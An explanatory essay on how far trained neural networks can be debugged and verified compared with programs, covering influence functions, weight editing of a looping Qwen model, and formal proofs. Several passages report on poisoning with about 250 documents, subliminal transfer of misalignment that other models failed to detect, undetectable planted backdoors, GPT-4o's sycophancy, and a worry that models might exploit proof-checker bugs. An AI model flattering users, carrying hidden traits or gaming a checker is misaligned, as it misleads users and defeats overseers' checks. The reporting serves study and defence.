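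Suspect changes are easier to test in source code than in a trained model. A programmer can build the program with and without each change, usually in minutes or hours. Testing every combination of the three changes OpenAI names would take 2³ = 8 training runs, each followed by a test for sycophancy, and ten changes would take 1,024. OpenAI's account describes no such experiment, and the company had tested the changes separately without finding the problem.

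Kane's description fits this case fairly well, since OpenAI's explanation is an informed guess. But reading the training set-up was of some use. People had designed it, including the new reward signal, and anyone who looked at that signal could have predicted that it would favour agreement, though not whether the other signals would still outweigh it.

### What if one example had been missing?

Training-data attribution is an attempt to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples by estimating how an output would have changed without one of them. The direct way to find out is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Someone could do this for each of the 1,000 names that Karpathy's name generator sees during training, but nobody could afford to do it for every example in a commercial model's training data.

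Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. The idea is easiest to see in a model with a single weight, *w*, which predicts the same delivery time for every order. Suppose five past deliveries took 20, 22, 24, 26 and 58 minutes. If the loss for a delivery that took *y* minutes is ½(*w* − *y*)², training settles on the average, 30 minutes. The effect of removing the slowest delivery is then roughly:

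change in *w* ≈ (1/*n*) × slope ÷ curvature

The slope is how fast the removed example's loss changes as *w* increases, which is *w* − *y* = 30 − 58 = −28. The curvature is how fast the average slope changes, which is 1 here. With *n* = 5, the estimate is −28/5 = −5.6 minutes. The other four deliveries average 23 minutes, so the true change is −7 minutes. The estimate improves as the data grows, and with 1,000 deliveries it would be off by 0.1 per cent.

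In a neural network, the slope becomes a list with one number per weight, and the curvature becomes a table, *H*, of how each slope changes as each weight moves. The estimated change in an output *f* is (1/*n*) ∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*, where ∇*L* is the list of slopes of the removed example's loss and ∇*f* is the list of how the output responds to each weight.

The method takes a lot of computation because the table is so large. For Karpathy's 4,192 weights it has about 17.6 million entries, and for 100 billion weights it would have 10²². Researchers therefore replace it with a simplified version that ignores most interactions between weights. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They also had to calculate slopes for every training example they wanted to consider, which for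 a full training set takes roughly as much computation as training on it again.

The formula also assumes that training has settled at the lowest possible loss and that removing an example moves the weights only slightly. Large models satisfy these conditions poorly, and results from 2025 are mixed. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* found that influence functions performed badly in most of its tests. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom worked back through every step of the training run and got estimates that closely matched real retraining. However, their models were fairly small, and the calculation has to be repeated for each output being explained.

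In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) searched 160 billion tokens for the texts that most influenced what an 8-billion-weight model had learned about particular facts. An ordinary keyword search was better at finding texts that stated the fact, but further training on the texts their method found did more to raise the model's probability of giving the right answer. Searching for documents that contain an error may therefore miss the documents that caused it. Vetter and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they searched for the documents behind emergent misalignment.

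### How much of the data is to blame?

Kane says that a model's faults come from the combined effect of large parts of its training data. Attribution could have trouble even detecting such a fault. If 200 web pages repeat the same false claim, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page has a tiny influence even though the 200 together are the whole cause. Grosse and colleagues found that a small share of the training text accounted for much of the influence on a typical answer, but that influence was still spread over too many passages for a handful to explain it.

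The best support for Kane comes from *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that wasn't just numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model chose the owl 12 per cent of the time, while the fine-tuned copy chose it more than 60 per cent of the time.

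Harmful traits can also be passed on this way. When the numbers came from a model that training on insecure code had made misaligned, the copy gave harmful answers to about 10 per cent of open-ended questions, compared with under 1 per cent for the original. Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from the data. They also asked other language models to look for traces of the trait in the data, but the models could not reliably find any.

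The numbers probably contain no message about owls that a reader could decode, because the effect mostly vanished when the two models did not start from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a simplified version of the explanation. If two models start out identical and one changes slightly, a small training step that makes the other imitate its outputs, on any subject, also moves the other's weights in the same general direction. No single list causes the owl preference, and inspecting all 10,000 would not help. A record of where the lists came from would help, because it would identify the owl-loving model as their source, much as a codebase's history identifies the author of a change.

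A fault in a trained model can come from a tiny part of its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 250 harmful documents can be enough to give a language model an unwanted behaviour, even when its training set is enormous. A fault can also come from thousands of examples that each look harmless, or from the combined effect of several reward signals, as OpenAI suspected with GPT-4o. A developer who sees only the bad behaviour doesn't know which of these causes to look for.

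### Reading a network's purpose from its weights

Another approach is to look for the fault in the finished network, without using the training data. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, published in November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked GPT-6 Astra to read, repair and write the weights of other networks. Takehi wrote that models may come to treat weights "like readable, editable code" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*).

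In the first experiment, they trained four small networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10-by-10 grid. They gave Astra one network's 17,253 weights as text and asked which game the network played. Astra, which could not run any code, named all four games correctly and was 99 per cent confident about Breakout.

This is much better than anyone would do by reading the raw numbers, but the networks were unusually easy to interpret. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that each input corresponds to one square of the grid and has a label such as "agent" or "moving objects". These labels helped Astra read the weights, much as variable names help a programmer read code. The size of the weights attached to an input shows how strongly it affects the network's output. In Breakout, the large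 weights for "agent" lie along the bottom row, where the player's paddle moves. Goedecke mapped the weights onto the grid with three lines of Python and thinks most people could recognise at least three of the games from the maps, though a commenter disagreed.

This ability is not limited to the strongest models. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) reports that a much smaller model gave correct answers for the three games it had finished by the time he wrote, taking between 46 and 65 minutes for each.

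Takehi and colleagues ran several other experiments, in which Astra had widely varying amounts of help. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that the summary makes these experiments sound like a single technique. The table follows Honnibal's breakdown, with some results from Maier (2026), *Weight-Space Programming*.

| Task for Astra | Weights | What it could use | Result |
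|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | The weights as text | 4 of 4 correct |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | The weights as text | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repair a network that drives a car | 172,000 | The weights as text and one recorded failure | Success rate rose from 0 to 100% |
| Name the language of a small text model | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 correct |
| Tell a sycophantic model from a normal one | 270 million | Python, without running the models | Failed all 4 attempts |
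| The same task | 270 million | Python, and a view of which words the models attend to | 3 of 3 correct |
| Improve a language model's mathematics | 800 million | Python and 50 batches of test runs | Score rose from 7.9 to 48.1% |

Astra also wrote game-playing networks from scratch. Its Breakout network scored 517 points on average, compared with 25 for one the researchers trained. Maier thinks this shows real skill at turning a hand-designed method into weights, which is different from understanding weights produced by training.

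The sycophancy test is the closest to what OpenAI needed in April 2025, and Astra could not do it from the weights alone. Astra later chose correctly between two models three times, but this is weak evidence, as Maier notes, because guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

### Removing a loop from Qwen

The repaired language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, is a small open model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. In this "thinking" mode it often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of room. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, 93 per cent of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the repair from the published logs:

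1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair was useful reasoning, and the other was a version of it that went round in circles.
2. It ran the eight texts through Qwen and recorded the residual stream, the layers' shared list of numbers, which is 1,024 long in this model.
3. It averaged the values for the looping texts, subtracted the average for the useful ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction, *u*, in which the stream shifts when the model loops.
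4. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own 1,024 output weights, *w*, to the stream. The product *u* · *w* measures how far those weights point towards looping.
5. Astra replaced *w* with *w* − α(*u* · *w*)*u*. With α = 1, the neuron no longer pushes along *u* at all. With α = 6, it pushes five times as hard in the opposite direction.
6. After trying various settings, Astra chose α = 6 for 64 neurons in each of two layers, the ones that wrote most along *u* in looping text.

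The edit changed 64 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model. Astra did not have to determine what each neuron means, which is the question in dispute over Cammarata's essay. It did check that the direction mattered by comparing scores on practice problems. The unedited model got about 9 per cent right, and removing a random direction gave 12.5 per cent. Removing *u* from every neuron in the two layers gave 33 per cent, and the final version got 55 per cent.

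| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

These steps are very similar to a programmer's. Astra reproduced the failure, narrowed it down to two layers, changed something there and tested the result. But the work was slow. Franzen reports 158 turns of conversation and 80 Python runs over 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting for a service to come back.

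Goedecke accepts the result but argues that a competent human researcher would have made the same edit, because subtracting a direction is an established way to change a model's behaviour. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) agree in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, and add that the prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem. Goedecke compares the edit to altering a compiled binary, which is impressive but rarely the best way to change a program. Whether a person or a machine does the reading matters little to the question of legibility. If the method is routine, some faults in trained networks could already be diagnosed.

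Maier questions how much the experiment can show. Astra made only one attempt at each limit on test runs. With 25 batches instead of 50, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1 per cent, so a second attempt might have gone quite differently. When Takehi and colleagues repeated the exercise on Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, the score rose from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent. They acknowledge that the edit let Qwen finish answers it could already work out, but did not make it better at mathematics. Maier also wanted a comparison with remedies that use fewer resources.

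Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen* (2026) reports that with thinking switched off, as its makers recommend, the unedited model scored between 44.0 and 51.7 per cent, depending on how one counts answers. A user could therefore have avoided most of the loops by changing a setting. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) used ordinary training to adjust between 140 and 139,750 weights, which took 2 to 9 minutes. With the best of these edits, the model scored about 46 per cent under the original conditions, compared with 52.1 per cent with Astra's edit in the same study.

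Syed's edit mostly affects the first three layers, while Astra's is in layers 15 and 19. Combined, with Syed's at half strength, the two edits scored 62.2 per cent. If Astra's edit had removed the only cause of the loops, adding Syed's should have helped little. Perhaps the loops have several causes, or both edits make the model less likely to loop without changing whatever starts the loops.

The repair also doesn't explain why training produced a model that loops. Programmers can trace a faulty line of code to the change that introduced it, because the project's history records who last altered each line. For a model, finding the weights responsible doesn't identify the cause in training, or vice versa. OpenAI had a theory about which part of training made GPT-4o sycophantic but didn't name any weights. Astra found weights that keep Qwen looping but didn't find a reason in its training.

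### Checking a repair for side effects

A programmer who reads the patch for Heartbleed can see that it affects only messages whose stated length is too large. Some patches are less clear, as the harmful fixes that Li and Paxson reported show, but a reader can often work out the limits of what a patch could affect.

The change to Qwen is also easy to describe exactly. At each token, it adds a multiple of *u* to the residual stream, and the multiple depends on how active the 128 edited neurons are. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, a demonstration by a software company, measured this multiple on four looping answers and one control. It was two to four times as large inside the loops as elsewhere in the same answers, so the edit was also acting on ordinary text. Nobody can tell from the edit alone how it changes the model's next word, because that depends on all the later layers.

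The remaining way to check the edit is to test it. Novaknown describes a replication by Jonathan Coletti, who ran the edited model with thinking switched off, where loops are rare. It did slightly worse than the original on all three tests, by 2.2 percentage points on MATH-500, 1.4 on GSM8K and 1.7 on IFEval. The 95 per cent interval for the MATH-500 loss runs from 0.1 to 4.3 points, so the true loss could be almost nothing. But lower scores are what one would expect if the edit does some harm when there is no loop to break. The three tests also don't cover everything the edit might harm, such as the model's ability to write songs with a refrain, which repeat on purpose.

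Programmers also rely on tests to catch side effects, and a model's developers can likewise add past failures to their test set. OpenAI, for example, said it would add tests for sycophancy to its reviews. But developers cannot assume that a model that passes one test will handle similar prompts correctly, because a model that stops flattering one user's business plan may still flatter another's.

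Barry's version of the Qwen repair tries to limit side effects from the start. Barry collected tokens from inside loops and from useful reasoning, then used a standard optimisation method to search for the smallest edit that pushes hard on the loop tokens and hardly at all on the reasoning tokens. No edit could meet all these conditions, so the method allows violations at a penalty. With Astra's direction, the method matched Astra's MATH-500 score while changing an eighth as many weights. Even an edit that met every condition would keep the push small only for the reasoning tokens Barry had collected.

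## What can be proved about programs and networks

Unlike Barry, programmers can sometimes guarantee what a change will do on every possible input, because they can prove it.

A short proof shows that the Heartbleed repair keeps OpenSSL from copying past the end of the message. OpenSSL copies the text that follows the first three bytes of the message, so the last byte it copies is byte 3 + payload. The repaired code copies the text only if 1 + 2 + payload + 16 ≤ length, which means 3 + payload ≤ length − 16. The copying therefore stops at least 16 bytes before the end of the message. This holds for all 65,536 possible values of payload and for every text, including those no tester would think to try.

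Formal verification does the same for larger systems. Somebody writes the proof in a formal language, and a computer checks every step.

### No checker works for every program

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

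No algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever output a negative bill. Suppose a checker could. Take any program P, and write a program Q that runs P, ignores its output, and then outputs a bill of minus £10. Q outputs a negative bill exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

Every automatic tool that looks for errors in code must therefore miss some, raise some false alarms or sometimes give no answer. But the theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs, so it is still possible to prove things about particular programs, especially those written with a proof in mind.

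Rice's theorem does not apply to a typical neural network, because the network does a fixed number of multiplications and additions and then stops, and it has a finite number of possible inputs. In principle, someone could try them all, but that would usually take too much computation.

### A kernel and a compiler

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, or minimal operating system core. It has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly code (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, 2026). The original proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. That is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work per line of code (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025).

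The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification states what each operation should do, an executable specification adds how each operation does it, and the C code is what people use. The researchers proved that the C code can do only what the executable specification allows, and that the executable specification can do only what the abstract one allows. Anything they prove about the short abstract specification also holds for the C code.

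The original proof of seL4 covered 7,500 lines of C but not 1,200 lines of boot code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. It also assumed that the assembly code, the compiler and the hardware were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a later proof that the binary does what the C code means, so the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the proofs, finished proving that seL4 keeps programs from learning one another's secrets on AArch64, a common type of processor. The proofs still do not cover what an attacker might learn by timing the kernel's responses.

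A proof for Linux's 32.4 million lines of code would take about 65,000 working years at half a person-day per line, compared with 106 working years to read the source files. The proof would probably take even longer, since Linux's developers did not design it for proof.

CompCert is a C compiler that has a proof that the binaries it produces behave as the source code specifies. In 2011, Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and two colleagues reported three years of tests with Csmith, a tool that generates random valid C programs to check whether compilers translate them correctly. They found more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at least once. CompCert's errors were in parts that its proof did not cover. After its developers fixed these, tests that used six years of processor time found no more wrong code, according to a passage that the seL4 project quotes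 on its website.

Random testing with Csmith found errors in the unverified parts of CompCert and none in the verified parts. Because the tests did not depend on CompCert's proof being right, this is unusually direct evidence that formal verification works in practice.

### Cheaper proofs

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software development. Early results in 2026 were modest. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on explanations of the steps in existing seL4 proofs. They gave it 660 theorems from the project, along with the definitions and earlier results each depends on. Isabelle accepted its proofs for 51.67 per cent of the theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06 per cent, for GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems. People had already done a large part of the work by stating all these theorems and working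 out which smaller results would lead to them.

General-purpose models had trouble with the project's own vocabulary. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes two reasoning models that recognised a theorem as part of seL4 but misused a command made for such proofs. The paper proposes having a model suggest one step at a time. Fixed rules repair small mistakes, Isabelle carries out the step, and other tools discard any approach that has a counterexample.

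By the summer, models could work on long proofs with little help. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes how Claude proved a recent theorem in financial mathematics. Traytel, who admits to being clueless about the field, mostly encouraged the model to keep going. After three weeks, it had finished an Isabelle proof of over 100,000 lines, half the length of seL4's.

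The largest software verification project came in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, which Google set up after Heartbleed to fuzz-test important open-source code. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines, 900 times as many as seL4's.

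These projects don't give a figure comparable to seL4's 20 person-years. Traytel's theorem is not about software, and proving security properties is less demanding than proving full correctness, since a secure library can still compute the wrong answer. Proof length isn't a reliable measure of work either, because a model may need many lines where an expert needs few. But proofs were so expensive because of the human labour they required, and in these projects the models did most of that work.

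People still have to decide what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude describe one of Anthropic's programs in a formal language, which led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, consider this an excellent way to find bugs. But they point out that a proof of this kind is about the formal description, so the program may still be wrong if it differs from that description.

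### What people prove about networks

For a network, people usually prove that small changes to an input leave the answer unchanged. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog". The photograph is a list of colour values, *x*. The claim to prove is that the network gives the same label to every list *x*′ in which no value differs from the corresponding one in *x* by more than a small amount, ε.

A photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each can go up or down one step or stay the same, there are 3^3,072 variants, a number with 1,466 digits. That is too many to test one by one, so verification tools work out the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer.

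Tracking only the range of each neuron's output often gives bounds that are too loose. For example, a network might take one input, *x*, between −1 and 1, and add the outputs of two neurons. The first neuron outputs *x*, or zero if *x* is negative. The second outputs −*x*, or zero if *x* is positive. The sum never exceeds 1, because the two neurons are never active together. A tool that tracks only ranges doesn't use this fact. It calculates that each output lies between 0 and 1, so its upper bound for the sum is 2. The tool can get the correct bound by handling positive and negative *x* separately, because in each case one neuron outputs zero and the other outputs at most 1.

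Each neuron that could be either active or zero may double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons there could be about 2 × 10^90 cases, as many as there are paths through a program with 300 branches in a row. Good tools calculate tighter ranges for the neurons' values so that they need to check both cases for only a few neurons.

No trick of this kind is likely to work quickly on every network. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a method that always solved it quickly would also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists think no such method exists. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B is true, or C is false", with 1 for true and 0 for false. For this condition, a neuron computes C − A − B and replaces any negative result with 0,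 so it outputs 1 when the condition is broken and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron for each condition, the outputs add up to zero only if the inputs solve the whole puzzle. A method that can tell whether the network ever outputs zero can therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution. A few more neurons ensure that only inputs of 0 and 1 count.

Katz and colleagues tested their own tool on 45 networks for a system that warns aircraft of collisions. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. One of the ten properties they checked was that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never reports that the way is clear. This safety rule covers a whole class of situations, and they could write it down because each input has a physical meaning. Some of the checks took days, and some never finished.

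Today's tools handle these networks easily. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 questions about the aircraft networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The table lists some of the competition's tasks.

| Network | Weights | What the tools had to prove or disprove | Settled |
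|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | The advice follows a safety rule | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a region gets the right label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to a picture don't change its label | 200 of 200 by one tool, 123 by the next best |
| Image network for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | Same | 178 of 200 |
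| VGG-16, an image network from 2014 | 138 million | Same | 18 of 18 |

In the main part of the competition, the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions (94 per cent), 1,182 of them by finding a counterexample. The runner-up was almost as good, and Claude had written most of it in two months.

Even VGG-16 is more than a thousand times smaller than the largest language models, and each proof about it covers one photograph, in some cases with changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers belong to the same family of networks as ChatGPT, but their designers limited them to two or three layers to make proof possible, and the networks label only about 60 per cent of pictures correctly. The perfect score on them also calls for some caution, because the designers had removed nearly all the pictures for which counterexamples could be found. They warn that a tool's false claims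 of proof may therefore go undetected on this task. The tool that scored 200 gave ten wrong answers or invalid counterexamples on other tasks.

The sentence classifier is the closest of these to what people want from a chatbot. Its task includes recognising when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a much smaller network classifies the list. For each sentence, the designers generated rewordings and drew the smallest box that contains all their lists. For 418 of 1,080 boxes, the tools proved that the small network gives the right label for every point in the box. These proofs don't cover the language model, so a new rewording may land outside the box, and a sentence with a different meaning may land inside it.

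### Shorter proofs through understanding

Verification tools use little information about how a network works. Jason Gross, who also worked on the proofs for the 123 libraries, tried with colleagues to use an explanation of a network to prove something about its performance. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this approach on very small, single-layer transformers that pick out the largest of a few numbers.

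The simplest way to prove that such a network is accurate is to run it on every input. If it takes four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. In Filan's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross says that checking them all takes a minute or so. But each further number multiplies the work by 64, so at that rate eight numbers would take about 32 years. Checking only half the inputs halves the work, but it can guarantee only 50 per cent accuracy.

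Somebody who understands the network can write a shorter proof. They may know, for instance, that its answer depends mainly on the largest number, the largest of the others and the number in the last position. They can then group the inputs by those three values, which gives at most 64^3, or 262,144, cases, and work out the worst possible result in each. This makes the proof about 64 times shorter. If their explanation of the network is wrong or incomplete, the worst results will be bad and the guaranteed accuracy will be low.

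The length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee therefore measure how well somebody understands a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading explanations on accuracy and simplicity. Compact proofs would test neuron labels more strictly than most of the tests in the dispute over Cammarata's essay, because a plausible label that misses part of what a neuron does would weaken the guarantee. Gross admires OpenAI's earlier labelling of neurons but complains that it is hard to judge.

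So far the method has worked only on toy problems, and the main obstacle is noise. Suppose 1,000 unimportant terms each add or subtract 0.01 from an output. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.3. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 10. Ruling that out requires examining the terms, which makes the proof long again.

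Superposition produces this kind of noise because its directions overlap slightly. The only general way to establish how much thousands of random directions overlap is to compare them pair by pair. Gross suggests training networks to suppress noise that serves no purpose, and arranging the remaining directions systematically instead of at random. He has not yet found an obstacle that looks insurmountable in theory, but nobody has a short proof for a network close to the size of the best models.

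### Why programs are easier to prove things about

A proof needs a formal statement of what people want, and no such statement exists for most of a language model's behaviour. For networks that label pictures, the usual claim is that small changes to a picture won't change its label. This claim is popular because people can state it for any such network without defining what a dog looks like, but it is weak, since a network that labels every picture "dog" satisfies it.

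Programs are also easier to prove things about because people can divide them into modules. The proof about the heartbeat routine assumes only that the rest of OpenSSL supplies the correct message length. In seL4, verifiers split each theorem into smaller ones, prove those, and reuse them in later proofs without going back to the code. If a programmer changes a function and the smaller theorem about it remains true, the proofs that rely on that theorem still hold. In a typical network, no part has a specified behavior that a proof about the other parts could rely on. Each neuron takes input from most of the previous layer, and further training can change all the weights at once.

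People can also make either kind of system easier to verify. Klein and colleagues chose seL4's design partly to keep the proof manageable, and its speed is still comparable to that of similar kernels. Networks lose more performance. Ladner and colleagues describe image networks that researchers trained to resist small changes in a way that can be proved. On photographs of ten kinds of object, the best network for changes of up to 2 steps in 255 was right 85 per cent of the time, and the best for changes of up to 8 steps was right 58 per cent of the time. Ordinary networks get well over 95 per cent. Even after this training, the winning tool could not settle some of the questions within 1,000 seconds.

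### A proof that nobody had read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper explaining the argument. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A person reading 200 lines an hour would need more than 42 working years to read it all.

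The next day, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Its members had established four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Lean's standard mathematical library, where experts had examined it.
2. The 17 million lines compile without errors. Dozens of people tried this.
3. The theorem at the end is the one in the library. Two independent tools compared them.
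4. Every step is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, went through the whole proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of these checkers took less than half an hour.

Such trust depends on the checkers, which are programs and can have bugs. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean relies on a small component, the kernel, to approve every proof. For years people found very few serious errors in the kernel, but in 2026 AI models found a number of them there and in other checkers. Some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of proving what they had asked for. Breitner had not seen a model try this unprompted, but in response he wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. That checker was one of those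 that approved Alpöge's proof.

Mathematicians therefore had good reason to believe the result before anyone could explain why it is true. They only had to read the short statement and trust the small checkers, which many people had examined. A text that is almost impossible to read in practice can still be trustworthy if it comes with a short statement of what it proves and a small, well-examined checker. Tools for verifying networks are moving in the same direction. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample, and the organisers eventually want each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

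Proofs may be the only defence against faults that someone has hidden well enough. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a network can plant a fault in it that no efficient inspection will detect. Cryptographers have also shown, under similar assumptions, how to scramble a program so that it still works but no efficient algorithm can determine which of two equivalent versions it came from. In both cases, a valid proof that the system has a particular property would still protect the user from hidden faults that break that property, because no such proof can exist for a system with one of those faults.
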